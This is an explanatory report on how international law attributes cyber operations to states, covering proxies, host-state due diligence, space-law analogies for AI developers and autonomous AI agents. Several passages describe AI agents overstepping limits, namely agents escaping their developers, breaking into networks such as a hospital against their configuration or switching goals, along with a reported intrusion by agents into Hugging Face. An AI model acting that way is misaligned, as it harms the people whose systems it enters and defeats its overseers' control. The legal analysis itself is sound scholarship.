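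Governments publish national positions to explain how they think international law applies to cyber operations. By 2025, the Cyber Law Toolkit had collected positions from 35 states and common positions from the African Union and the European Union, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Law Toolkit 2025 Update Strengthens Global Legal Framework for Cybersecurity*. Belgium published a position in 2025, and Slovenia published one in 2026.

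A state's position can influence how other states interpret existing law and may contribute to new customary law, according to *A Compendium of Good Practices* (2024), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A position does not create a new rule by itself. According to HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook*, a 2025 handbook warns governments that others may sometimes take their silence as acceptance.

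The positions agree on the basic grounds for attribution but differ on details. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway expressly accept effective control for cyber operations. Germany requires control over a specific operation or set of operations, but does not require the state to understand or influence every technical detail. This reading is sensible because a government that orders an attack may leave the choice of malware to specialists. Ireland says that a state may take ownership of a private operation through "support, approval and/or acquiescence". That appears broader than Article 11, under which approval alone is not enough.

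| Text | Is it binding? | What it contributes on proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution rules in the Articles on State Responsibility | Yes, as customary law | The grounds on which a proxy's acts become a state's |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | No | Experts' view of how those grounds apply to cyber operations |
| UN statement on proxies | Not in itself, though it overlaps with binding law | A commitment not to use proxies for internationally wrongful acts |
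| National positions | Not in themselves | Evidence of what governments believe the law requires |

Russia has called for a universal, legally binding instrument on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*. A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, took over the discussions in March 2026. Chatham House expects limited progress there on accountability for proxies, because the disagreements that held back the previous working group remain.

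### What evidence a government needs

International law has no single standard of proof for accusing another state of a cyber operation. The Articles do not deal with evidence, and courts vary the standard with the case. They may ask which side's evidence is more persuasive or require clear and convincing proof. For exceptionally grave charges such as genocide, the ICJ has required evidence that is "fully conclusive".

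Outside court, the prevailing view is that a government needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. It may lawfully expel a diplomat on a mistaken suspicion, but it may not lawfully disable the wrong state's servers. Estonia holds that a state needs reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil insists that the difficulty of tracing hackers does not justify lowering the standard. These positions are compatible, but neither specifies exactly how much evidence is enough.

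A government that accuses another state of a cyber operation does not have to publish its evidence. Canada, France, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States have said so, and no state has asserted a legal duty to disclose evidence in a published national position. Germany nevertheless thinks that an accuser should give information and reasons and, if circumstances permit, try to clarify the allegations with the accused state. Russia argues that states should not make public accusations without technical evidence.

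### Where Chinese and European lawyers differ

In December 2025, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published a study by two Chinese and two European legal academics. They agree that the attribution rules in the Articles are customary law and apply to cyber operations. They regard effective control as the current test, although they think states could eventually adopt overall control as a special rule for cyberspace.

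Both teams reject the proposal that a state should have to prove its innocence when an attack comes from its infrastructure. Supporters argue that the state where the servers are located has better access to the facts. The study finds no basis for the proposal in existing law.

The teams disagree mainly about evidence:

| Question | Chinese team | European team |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case outside court? | Generally the victim state | The accuser should support its claim, but a formal burden of proof belongs in dispute settlement |
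| Must evidence reach a minimum standard before countermeasures or self-defence? | Yes, though the standard may be hard to define | The law sets no specific standard, but a state that is wrong may be responsible for its response |
| May a state rely on evidence it obtained unlawfully? | In principle no, and a response based on it should not be regarded as lawful | Yes, if the attribution is correct, but it must answer for how it obtained the evidence |

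The disagreement over unlawfully obtained evidence probably matters most in practice. Investigators may need to secretly enter a network in another state to find out who used it, which can violate that state's sovereignty. In the Chinese team's view, the victim state might then know who attacked it but be unable to use that evidence to justify countermeasures. The team bases this view on good faith and other general principles of law.

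The European view has better support in the case law. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ condemned the way the United Kingdom had gathered evidence in Albanian waters but still relied on it. International courts have not developed a general rule against such evidence. But that precedent concerns what a court may consider and does not settle what a government may do on its own.

The Chinese team also warns that secret evidence makes mistaken accusations more likely and could lead to unjustified countermeasures or use of force. AI tools may help investigators analyse large amounts of data, but according to the study, using them does not lower the standard of proof. Investigators still have to justify how they got from the data to a named state, which may be difficult if they cannot explain how the software reached its result.

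### Volunteer hackers in Ukraine

Both Russia and Ukraine have encouraged civilians to take part in the war online. The IT Army of Ukraine is a volunteer hacking group that supports Ukraine. Killnet, on the Russian side, has attacked banks, medical facilities and civilian airports.

A general appeal for help does not make every volunteer's attack an act of the state, as the ICJ decided about Khomeini's 1979 appeal to students. According to Chatham House, suggesting targets is not enough either. But instructions do not have to be detailed. If an official tells volunteers to disable a named railway's ticketing system that night, the attack is probably attributable to the state. Attribution is less clear if the official posts a list of useful targets and the volunteers treat it as an order.

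Most volunteers are civilians, because a group that organises only through open online communication lacks the command structure required for combatant status. But a volunteer who uses a smartphone app to send tactical intelligence to advancing troops may be taking a direct part in hostilities.

In 2023, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers and four obligations for states. One rule prohibits cyber operations against medical and humanitarian facilities, and another prohibits malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian objects indiscriminately. The list is guidance, but the humanitarian law it is based on binds states and individual hackers.

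Killnet and the IT Army told the BBC that year that they would follow the rules, and Killnet's leader circulated a Russian translation of them on Telegram. These promises are encouraging but weak evidence of compliance, since a group can make one without changing its targets. Other hacktivist groups have not agreed to the rules.

Governments have duties regarding volunteer hackers even when they do not control them. They may not encourage attacks on hospitals or other civilian objects, and they must make the law known to hackers, suppress violations, and prosecute or extradite people suspected of the most serious crimes.

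Volunteer hackers may be guilty of war crimes whether or not a state is responsible for their acts. In December 2025, the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court published a policy under which it intends to treat crimes committed by cyber means like any others. Ukraine's security service has said it is submitting evidence to the court about attacks on Kyivstar, the country's largest telecoms operator. It attributes the attacks to Sandworm.

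### What has restrained proxies

Chatham House found no public evidence that years of takedowns, indictments and sanctions had made Russia rely less on proxies. These measures have worked better against individual groups. In February 2024, an international police operation seized the infrastructure of LockBit, a criminal group that supplied ransomware to affiliates. LockBit returned online, but it lost credibility with its affiliates and its activity fell sharply.

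Another operation took down more than 100 servers belonging to NoName057(16), the second group in the Dubranova case. The authorities also warned its volunteers that they could face prosecution, and believed some of the less committed then left. But pro-Russian groups have continued to attack websites in NATO countries, and new groups have replaced some of those disrupted.

The effect of sanctions is harder to measure. In July 2025 the United Kingdom sanctioned 18 GRU officers, but people on such lists often have few assets in the West. Criminal charges at least make foreign travel risky. Dubranova was arrested outside the United States and extradited, and South Korea and Italy have handed over Russians linked to the Phobos ransomware.

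Chatham House recommends more pressure on the businesses that proxies depend on, including hosting companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and suppliers of malware. It also proposes a permanent group to coordinate sanctions that includes at least the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Australia, Canada and Japan. The group would prepare evidence against known networks before the next major attack. These measures seem more achievable than changing the rules on attribution, because governments can sanction a supplier without proving that a state controlled its customers.

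The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, applies similar pressure to the market for commercial hacking tools, aiming to limit their spread and irresponsible use. Chatham House considers it an early model for sustained international action, but notes that adoption and enforcement of such initiatives remain uneven. Focusing on specialist suppliers also has limits when attackers can use general-purpose AI products, as in the Claude Code campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025.

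## A state's duty to prevent harm by private actors, 1941–2026

A government that had no part in a private attack may still break international law by failing to prevent or stop it. Suppose a criminal gang rents servers in one country and uses AI agents to lock patient records in another. The victim's government identifies the servers and asks the host government to shut them down, but the host's police ignore the request for a week. The host state is responsible for the police's inaction, though not for the attack itself, if it had a duty to intervene, because the police are a state organ.

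A state's duty to prevent harm by private actors is known as due diligence, and arbitrators applied it to Britain over the *Alabama* in 1872. Some governments describe it as an alternative to the Articles on State Responsibility, for cases where they could not otherwise hold a state responsible. Schmid and Erceiş find that view unconvincing in *The Attribution of Omissions* (2023). The Articles already cover omissions, and an omission is usually much easier to attribute to a state than the attack itself. Establishing what the state was required to do is harder than attributing the omission.

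### Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted into Washington, in the United States, and damaged crops and trees. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and to submit the rest of the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that sends fumes into another state and causes serious injury there. It required the injured state to prove the injury by clear and convincing evidence. The tribunal found no new damage since October 1937, but it imposed controls on the smelter's operations to prevent future damage.

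The tribunal called Canada "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter", as if the company's acts were Canada's own. But it then described Canada's duty as making sure the smelter complied, which is closer to due diligence. The award is also a narrow precedent. The tribunal knew of no earlier international case on air pollution, so it relied heavily on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states.

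The tribunal also cited a Swiss case about a shooting range in the canton of Aargau that endangered people in neighbouring Solothurn. The Swiss Federal Court allowed shooting to resume after planned improvements, although some risk remained. It reasoned that a range near a border needed no more precautions than one in the middle of a canton. The tribunal used the case to show that a duty to protect neighbours does not require a state to remove every danger.

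On 22 October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed dozens of sailors. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the ICJ considered whether Albania must have known about the mines, regardless of who had laid them. It held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of an unlawful act there or shift the burden of proof. But because a victim can rarely investigate inside another country, the Court accepted circumstantial evidence that left no reasonable doubt.

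Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired on foreign ships. Experts estimated that the minelayers needed at least two hours to lay the mines, the nearest of which was only 500 metres from the shore. In January 1949 the experts had a motor ship sail without lights past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers saw and heard it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

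In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Albania should therefore have warned the British ships about the mines in its waters. Its lookouts reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, yet the Court found that "nothing was attempted" to prevent the disaster, and that Albania owed compensation.

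The Court inferred that Albania actually knew, so the judgment is weaker support for holding a state responsible when it merely should have known. The case also involved a bay that coastguards could watch from a hill, whereas a government usually sees far less of what customers do on rented servers.

### The genocide and climate cases

The ICJ went further on both knowledge and territory in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007). The court held that the Srebrenica massacre was not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had violated its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it. The duty applied even though the killings took place outside Serbia, because it depended on a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, and Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs.

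Serbia had to use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, even if it was not certain that genocide would follow. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that the deep hatred between the two sides should have alerted Serbia to the possibility. Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway, although doubt about whether they would have worked spared it from paying compensation. The Court said it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, so the ruling does not automatically extend to ordinary cybercrime.

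In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the UN General Assembly's request. It said that states have a duty to regulate private companies' greenhouse gas emissions, and that a failure to do so is the state's own conduct. Some governments had argued that these emissions are not attributable to states, but the court said that the question of attributing the companies' conduct therefore "does not arise".

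A state must monitor and enforce a law as well as pass it. This duty is part of customary law and exists alongside the climate treaties. Foster points out in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that the duty will bind the United States even after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect.

Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one is the clearest judicial statement that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private business. It concerns environmental harm, which weakens it as a precedent for AI. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Penelope Ridings, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on due diligence, asked whether the Court had opened the way to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. On the narrower reading, due diligence only describes how carefully a state must carry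 out duties it already has. If a private AI agent stole a government's files, that government would then need to find another rule that required the host state to act.

### What a state must know and do

The climate opinion and the work on cyber operations suggest four main questions about any failure to act.

**Knowledge.** The state must know of the danger or, on the broader view, have good reason to know. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) reports that, for cyber operations, a UN expert group referred in 2021 to a state that is aware of the activity or has received notice in good faith. The victim can therefore often establish knowledge by sending the host government the server addresses and evidence of the attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also covers what a state objectively should have known (constructive knowledge).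 New Zealand says any binding duty in cyberspace should require actual knowledge.

**Seriousness of harm.** In environmental law, the duty arises only when there is a risk of significant harm, and the Tallinn rule applies only to operations with serious adverse consequences. States have not agreed on a threshold for cyber operations. Defacing a website would probably not be serious enough, but shutting down a hospital's emergency department probably would be. Under the climate opinion, a state must take more care as harm becomes more likely or more serious.

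The law adjusts for capacity, so a wealthy state with a large cyber agency has to do more than a poor state without one. The ICJ accepted that a state without the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault, though it also said that limited means do not justify undue delay. Adjusting for capacity addresses a good objection in *The responsibility to inspect*, published by the Indian think tank ORF, that a uniform standard would be unfair to developing countries that cannot monitor large populations and many types of infrastructure.

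The state must take reasonable measures to prevent the harm, but it does not have to succeed. The Tallinn experts counted ineffective measures as a breach if better ones were feasible. In the hospital example, the host state might order the server company to suspend the gang's accounts and preserve its records. It would then probably have met its duty, even if the gang moved to another country. A letter asking the company to act would probably not be enough if the police had the power to seize the servers.

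A state that breaches its duty to prevent harm owes compensation only for the damage its breach caused. The ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the two. If AI agents copied the hospital's files within an hour and the host government learned of the attack the next day, the government's slow response may have been unlawful but did not cause the theft.

### Must a state act before an attack begins?

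A state's duty to stop an attack from its territory is clearest when the attack is under way and the government knows about it. Whether the state must act earlier is disputed. The Tallinn Manual rejects a general duty to take preventive measures, although its rule can apply to a particular operation that someone is about to launch. Its experts doubted that states had accepted a wider duty, which could also push governments to monitor all internet traffic. The 2021 UN report likewise includes no duty to monitor all activity on a state's territory.

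Under environmental law, a state must assess the risks of certain activities before they begin, and it may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities also require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm, or at least to minimise the risk.

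At least one government has adopted a workable middle position, under which a state need not monitor everyone but must take reasonable steps once it knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to cause serious harm abroad. This fits the duty's focus on knowledge. The rule would not cover an AI agent that attacks without anyone intending it to, unless it also applied to dangerous activities. The state could regulate those activities in advance without reading anyone's messages, since it can usually identify the companies that train the most capable models.

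### The dispute over cyberspace

Under a voluntary UN norm of 2015, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts through information and communications technologies. Like the wording of the UN statement on proxies, this wording fits purely private attacks badly. The *Tallinn Manual* deals with this by covering private attacks that would have violated international law if the host state had carried them out.

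The Tallinn experts regarded due diligence as binding. According to Chatham House, most states that have published positions on cyber operations agree, as do the European Union and the African Union in their common positions. These states include Estonia, France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Costa Rica. They argue that the rule in Corfu Channel follows from a state's sovereignty over its territory, and that a new technology does not need a new rule.

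The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that the duty is customary law. Customary law requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The United Kingdom argues that this practice is missing, since states themselves describe the norm as non-binding. Israel has observed voluntary cooperation, such as computer emergency teams exchanging information, but no widespread practice that states regard as compulsory. New Zealand is not yet convinced that a specific duty for cyberspace exists.

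Supporters think the general duty of due diligence applies to cyberspace unless states have made an exception, while opponents want evidence of state practice in cyberspace itself. The supporters' starting point is better, since governments already agree that international law applies there. But opponents can reply that even outside cyberspace, it is disputed whether due diligence is a general rule.

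In *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and de Souza Dias find a patchwork of protective duties in existing law, so a state can have a duty even without a single special cyber rule. This patchwork helps a victim whose case falls under an accepted duty, such as the duty to protect embassies, more than it helps one whose trade secrets a gang has stolen.

Whether the duty is binding matters because breach of a binding duty can give the victim state a right to take countermeasures, as France and Switzerland have explicitly said. It is unsettled whether the victim may disable the gang's servers directly or must aim its response at the host government. A country that hosts many data centres could face numerous claims, which may explain some of the reluctance to accept a binding duty.

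CCDCOE's *Due diligence* treats the duty as binding but also records a proposal to use due diligence as a standard of attribution. Under that much harsher rule, a negligent host state could become responsible for the attack itself. The established approach holds the state responsible only for its own failure to exercise due diligence, and there is little reason to abandon it.

The International Law Commission began a project on due diligence in 2025 and received Ridings's first report in 2026. Ridings says that states have been asked for examples of their practice to help with the second report, and that the General Assembly's legal committee was due to debate the first report from 26 October. The project may eventually clarify the rule for cyberspace, but its form is still undecided.

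### The Outer Space Treaty

Space law makes it harder for a state to disclaim responsibility for a private company's actions. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for their "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The appropriate state must also provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities. The provision was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies as well.

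Many lawyers read Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty as making a company's space activities count as the state's own, whether or not the state controls the company. Others read it as a strict duty to supervise. On the first reading, if a company breaks a rule that binds its state, the state may be responsible even if its officials supervised the company carefully.

In January 2018 the American company Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. The regulator feared that the satellites were too small to track reliably. It later reached a $900,000 settlement with the company. Licensing had not prevented the launch, but the United States could enforce its law against a known company.

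The 1972 Liability Convention separately requires a launching state to compensate other states for damage that its space object causes on Earth, even without fault, but for damage in space the claimant must show fault. Several states can count as launching states for the same object, including the state that arranges the launch and the state whose territory is used, so the claimant does not have to identify a single correct defendant.

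### A similar rule for AI developers

AI has no equivalent of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, so states would have to agree on one. The main reason to do so is that victims would no longer need to establish what a foreign regulator knew. Governments would also have a stronger incentive to supervise companies whose systems can cause serious harm abroad. As with early spaceflight, only a few companies build the most capable systems, and governments know who they are.

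The comparison becomes weaker once a model leaves its developer. A satellite has an owner and an orbit, but people in many countries can copy and change a model whose weights are public. Suppose a Brazilian customer uses an American company's agent in an Irish data centre to attack a Kenyan bank. Brazil, the United States and Ireland are all connected to the attack, and it is unclear whose "national activity" it is. Joint responsibility would help Kenya recover its losses, but it could also make Ireland responsible for a model it did not license and a customer it could not identify.

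Governments also have more to lose than in 1967, when there was little private activity in space. The United States and China would have to accept responsibility for large existing industries, and one company's accident could expose its government to countermeasures. That risk might encourage better supervision, but might also lead officials to conceal accidents.

It seems more defensible to adopt a narrower rule that makes a state responsible for the agents a frontier developer runs itself, during training, testing or internal work, and leaves misuse by customers to due diligence. The developer has the most control in those settings, and its government knows whom to supervise. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a similarly limited treaty, with binding rules only for extreme cross-border risks from systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. The proposal follows the model of bank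 regulation after 2008, when governments agreed common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system.

Governments could also make companies pay for such harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they had taken care to avoid it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws on nuclear liability and vaccine compensation for ways to share such costs, including pooled funds, but warns that rivalry between states makes cooperation difficult. These schemes could compensate victims more reliably than a claim between governments, but the host state would still have its own duty to prevent harm.

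### What diligence would require of a host state

No treaty lists what a government must do about frontier AI developers. The table adapts existing duties to four possible measures. Only the legal basis in the last column comes from case law, and most of those cases concern other kinds of harm.

| Measure | What the host state would do | Closest legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Set conditions for developing or running the most capable systems, and suspend work that breaches them | Duty to regulate private operators and enforce the rules |
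| Testing | Require checks on dangerous capabilities and containment, including before internal use | Duty to assess the risk of significant cross-border harm |
| Incident reports | Make developers tell a regulator promptly when an agent gets out of control | Duty of vigilance |
| Notice to victims | Warn the affected state and share the information needed to stop the attack | Corfu Channel |

The duty to warn has the strongest legal basis, because the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in the Corfu Channel case (1949) for failing to give a warning. Warning other states also takes little effort and can help even when the host state cannot stop the AI agents. The host state should not wait to determine who was at fault before giving the warning.

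A duty to require licences is harder to derive from current law, because states can usually choose their own means of preventing harm. A state might rely on inspections and heavy penalties instead. A purely voluntary system would be difficult to defend if companies ignored it and the government had no power to intervene.

If a state were responsible only for dangers it actually knew about, it could limit its responsibility by not asking companies for incident reports. A constructive knowledge test removes much of that advantage, because the state could still be responsible for dangers a reasonable regulator would have found. What a state can reasonably be expected to foresee also changes with experience. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government that hosts developers of similar agents could hardly call another such intrusion unforeseeable.

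A state could also supervise the companies that supply computing power. Luo (2026) notes that cloud providers can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and restrict access. Under Luo's proposed framework, the state would meet its own duty by regulating these providers, with stricter requirements where the harm would be more serious or the provider has more knowledge and control. Luo does not argue that international law binds the providers directly. Such regulation could reach a dangerous deployer in a country that has data centres but no frontier developer. It would do little about a model that runs on the attacker's own computers.

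Even if a government took all these measures, an AI agent belonging to a company in its territory might escape and damage a foreign network. Under due diligence, the state would not be responsible for the damage if its precautions had been reasonable, and the victim would have to seek compensation from the company.

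## Whether a machine's acts can be a state's acts, 2012–2026

If an army's AI agent, rather than a private company's, damages a foreign network, the victim will want to hold the government responsible for the attack itself. But the Articles on State Responsibility attribute to a state the conduct of people and of bodies made up of people, and an AI agent is neither.

Many lawyers treat the machine as a tool, so attribution depends on the person or organ that used it. A stricter view requires control over the machine's particular act. One proposal would treat the most autonomous weapons as agents of the state, much like its organs.

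The debate began mainly with weapons. In 2012, the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Autonomous cyber capabilities break into computers instead of firing at people, but they raise the same question of whether a machine's acts can be attributed to a state.

### The machine as a tool

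Samuli Haataja applies the tool view to cyber operations in a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021). One of his examples is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Once released, it spread, identified its targets and delivered its payload without human direction, but its developers knew in advance how it would behave.

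Mayhem was less predictable. It won a 2016 contest, run by a US defence research agency, in which automated systems attacked each other's software and defended their own. Mayhem selected which flaws to patch and adapted to its opponents, often in ways that surprised its developers.

In Haataja's view, software remains linked to people even when it takes steps nobody foresaw. If a state organ deploys the software, the resulting conduct is still the state's.

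In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin reaches a similar result but looks more closely at whose conduct counts. She starts from the International Law Commission's premise that every act of a state involves some human action or omission. A soldier who uses image recognition as a visual aid clearly supplies that human conduct. The operator of an air-defence system in automatic mode may not, with little time to stop an attack and little information about it. The relevant conduct is then the decision of the commanders or politicians who deployed the system and set its limits.

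Many systems fall in between, because they recommend targets and leave the decision to an operator. The operator may be unable to evaluate the recommendations as fast as they arrive and may just accept them. Boutin would then also consider the conduct of the officials who chose to use the system.

Within one army, the state's responsibility is the same whether the relevant conduct is the operator's or the commander's, because both are state organs. The distinction could matter if the operator works for someone else. Suppose a ministry selects an AI agent for breaking into foreign networks, sets its limits and hires a company whose employee approves each intrusion within two seconds. If the relevant conduct is the employee's approval, the victim has to attribute a company's conduct to the state, whereas Article 4 applies directly if it is the ministry's decision. Boutin's approach seems better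 here, because the ministry made the main choices when it selected the agent and set its limits.

A government's choice of system can also be unlawful in itself. Boutin argues that before developing or buying military AI, a state must check whether it can operate within the state's obligations, and that wilful blindness is no excuse. According to the Lieber Institute, explaining the law to private suppliers and their engineers does not absolve states or commanders of their own obligations.

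### Must someone control the particular act?

On the stricter view, a fully autonomous machine's conduct is attributable to a state only if the state has direct and effective control over the machine. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, traces this view to a 2016 article by Castel and Castel on artificial superintelligence.

The best argument for this view is the Commission's premise about human conduct. If a system changes its own rules after release and attacks something nobody had in mind, its connection to the person who launched it may be too weak to support attribution. Boutin accepts that this could happen with future systems.

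However, the stricter view is hard to defend as a statement of current law. Effective control is a test for private people and groups under Article 8, whereas Article 4 does not require the state to control what its organs do. A state is responsible for what a soldier does on duty even when the soldier disobeys orders, so it would be odd to require closer control over the software the soldier uses.

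The stricter view also conflicts with how courts have treated simpler weapons. When the CIA's hired crews mined Nicaragua's ports in 1984, nobody chose which ship would set off a mine, yet the International Court of Justice (ICJ) attributed the mining to the United States. Under the stricter view, a government could avoid responsibility by removing human supervision from its weapons, which is the opposite of what the law should encourage.

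Boutin argues that attribution depends on a causal link between human conduct and the breach, while Pacholska holds that it follows from legal rules and does not require proof of cause and effect. The International Law Commission's commentary supports Pacholska, since it bases attribution on legal criteria and not merely on factual causation.

Causation still matters in practice, because the victim has to connect the human decision it relies on with the breach it alleges. The connection is easy to show if a commander launched an agent against a foreign network last week, but much harder if a minister funded the underlying research five years ago.

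### Treating a weapon as a state agent

Pacholska illustrates the problem with a scenario in which an automated weapon system guards a military base near a front line. Civilians flee a nearby village at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves against the fighters pursuing them. They approach the base and do not respond to its warnings. A fully autonomous version of the system identifies them as a threat and fires without human confirmation.

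Pacholska finds that the state is responsible under existing law, because the commander is a state organ and the wrongful conduct was the decision to use a weapon that would fire without further checks. She is concerned about fairness to the commander, who could face disciplinary or criminal proceedings even if the weapon had passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions similar to its tests.

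She therefore suggests that the law could in future treat fully autonomous weapons as state agents and attribute their conduct to the state, as it does the conduct of state organs. By "fully autonomous", she means machine-learning weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a predetermined framework. No such weapons existed when she wrote. She relies mainly on a 1949 opinion in which the ICJ described an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". She argues that this definition could extend to objects, although the Court had people in mind.

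Boutin considers a similar approach, which would treat an advanced AI system as acting on the state's instructions or under its control within the meaning of Article 8. She resists it because it implies that AI systems are independent agents and supports giving them legal personality. Pacholska answers that her own category would apply only to state responsibility and would give machines no moral or legal status.

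That answer removes most of the objection, but it leaves little reason to call the weapon an agent. States could agree to be responsible for what their autonomous weapons do, much as they accepted liability for their space objects.

The proposal would also change less for peacetime hacking than for warfare. Many rules on targeting depend on what a commander knew and checked, so the state's breach can be hard to separate from the commander's fault. A violation of sovereignty generally requires no fault, so if a military unit sends an agent into a foreign network without permission, the state may be responsible even if every officer acted carefully.

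### Control over the proxy and control over the software

Article 4 makes the case against a state's own army legally simple because the victim only has to show that a state organ deployed the system in its official capacity. It does not matter who picked the target, whether the operator understood the software or whether anyone was watching. The related papers *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) make this point about autonomous cyber weapons. The second notes that other writers more often rely on Article 8, which would make such a case needlessly difficult.

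Article 8 does apply when a proxy deploys the agent, but "control" could then refer to two different things. The legal test concerns the state's control over the proxy's operation. How well the proxy controls its software is a separate, technical question. A government that ordered an operation remains responsible for it even if the militia carrying it out supervises its agent badly, and a militia may supervise its agent closely without any government being involved.

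An agent that picks its own targets makes the legal test harder to apply. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ required instructions for each operation in which violations occurred, not just for a group's activities in general. If a government tells hackers to disrupt a neighbour's public services and their agent attacks forty systems over a month, it is unclear whether this is one operation or forty.

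James Crawford, whom Haataja cites, thought instructions could leave the method open. If they were ambiguous or open-ended, he thought a state could be responsible for acts incidental to the task or conceivably within its scope. Germany's published position also accepts control over a set of operations. On this broader reading, the whole campaign is one operation, and an attack on a public hospital is probably part of it.

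A stricter court might ask for evidence about each target, but none would exist if no person had selected the targets. The broader reading is preferable because a government should not benefit when its proxy hackers let software make a choice they would otherwise have made themselves.

If a state gave a group no instructions to carry out an attack, the victim has to prove that the state directed or controlled it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that effective control includes the ability both to make parts of an operation happen and to stop them. Giving a group a copy of an AI agent should count for no more than giving it any other tool.

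The result may differ if the government keeps the agent on its own servers and lets the militia use it. If intelligence officers send the agent commands, those commands are the state's own conduct under Article 4, even if the officers have no authority over the militia. The power to cut off access is much weaker evidence for attribution, since commercial AI providers have that power over all their customers.

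AI agents could also make instructions easier to prove. A human proxy may receive an order in a conversation that leaves no trace, whereas an agent usually needs a written goal and may keep a log of its steps. However, the state or the proxy will normally hold these records, which makes them difficult for the victim to obtain.

### When the software exceeds its instructions

Article 7 makes a state responsible when its organs exceed their authority. Applying it to software by analogy may seem natural when, for example, an army configures its AI agent to avoid hospitals but the agent enters one anyway.

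Article 7 applies directly to state organs, without analogy. Haataja explains that attribution under Article 7 depends on whether the official acted in an official capacity, regardless of whether the software stayed within its limits. If the commander launched the agent while on duty, the intrusion is the state's act. The result changes only if the official acted privately, as in Haataja's example of an official who secretly alters Stuxnet to disrupt a competitor of the family business. Even then, using computer infrastructure known to belong to a state agency could make the operation appear official.

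The law would need an analogy with human agents if it treated the system itself as a state agent. The practical reason for Article 7 would apply well to machines, since it is at least as hard for victims to prove how an army configured its software as to prove what orders it gave a soldier.

But Article 7 also depends on a distinction between official and private acts, which makes no sense for software. Courts would need another limit, such as an exception for systems that an outsider has hijacked. Otherwise, a state could be responsible for everything its hijacked system did.

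For a proxy under Article 8, what matters is whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission. Haataja takes two useful examples from the Tallinn Manual:

- A state authorises a company to attack another state's industrial control systems, and the malware spreads to a third state and causes damage there. The damage is attributable to the state that authorised the attack.
- A state instructs a company to produce malware for use against one country, and the company uses it against another. The second attack is not attributable.

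In the first example the malware went further than planned, while in the second the company did. This suggests that a state that orders an operation bears the risk that the software will go further than planned, but not the risk that the proxy will misuse it. An agent that enters a hospital's network through a supplier's shared password while pursuing its assigned goal resembles the spreading malware. If the agent switches to a different goal, neither example fits and the law is unsettled.

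### One hospital, four deployers

Suppose someone in State A gives an AI agent the goal of disrupting government networks in State B's capital and lets it choose which systems to attack. The agent breaks into a public hospital that no person chose as a target and locks the patient records. State B has traced the agent to its deployer. The table covers only attribution; State B would also have to prove that the intrusion breached an obligation.

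| Deployer | Rule | What State B must establish | Is the intrusion State A's act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military command | Article 4 | A unit of State A's armed forces launched the agent in its official capacity | Yes |
| Contractor with legal power to attack foreign networks | Article 5 | State A's law grants that power, and the contractor was exercising it | Yes |
| Contractor without that power | Article 8 | State A ordered, directed or controlled the operation | Yes, if the hospital was within the mission or incidental to it |
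| Militia | Article 8 | State A instructed, directed or controlled the campaign | Yes with that proof, but not because of money, shelter or software alone |
| Company acting on its own | None | Nothing would suffice unless State A was involved | No |

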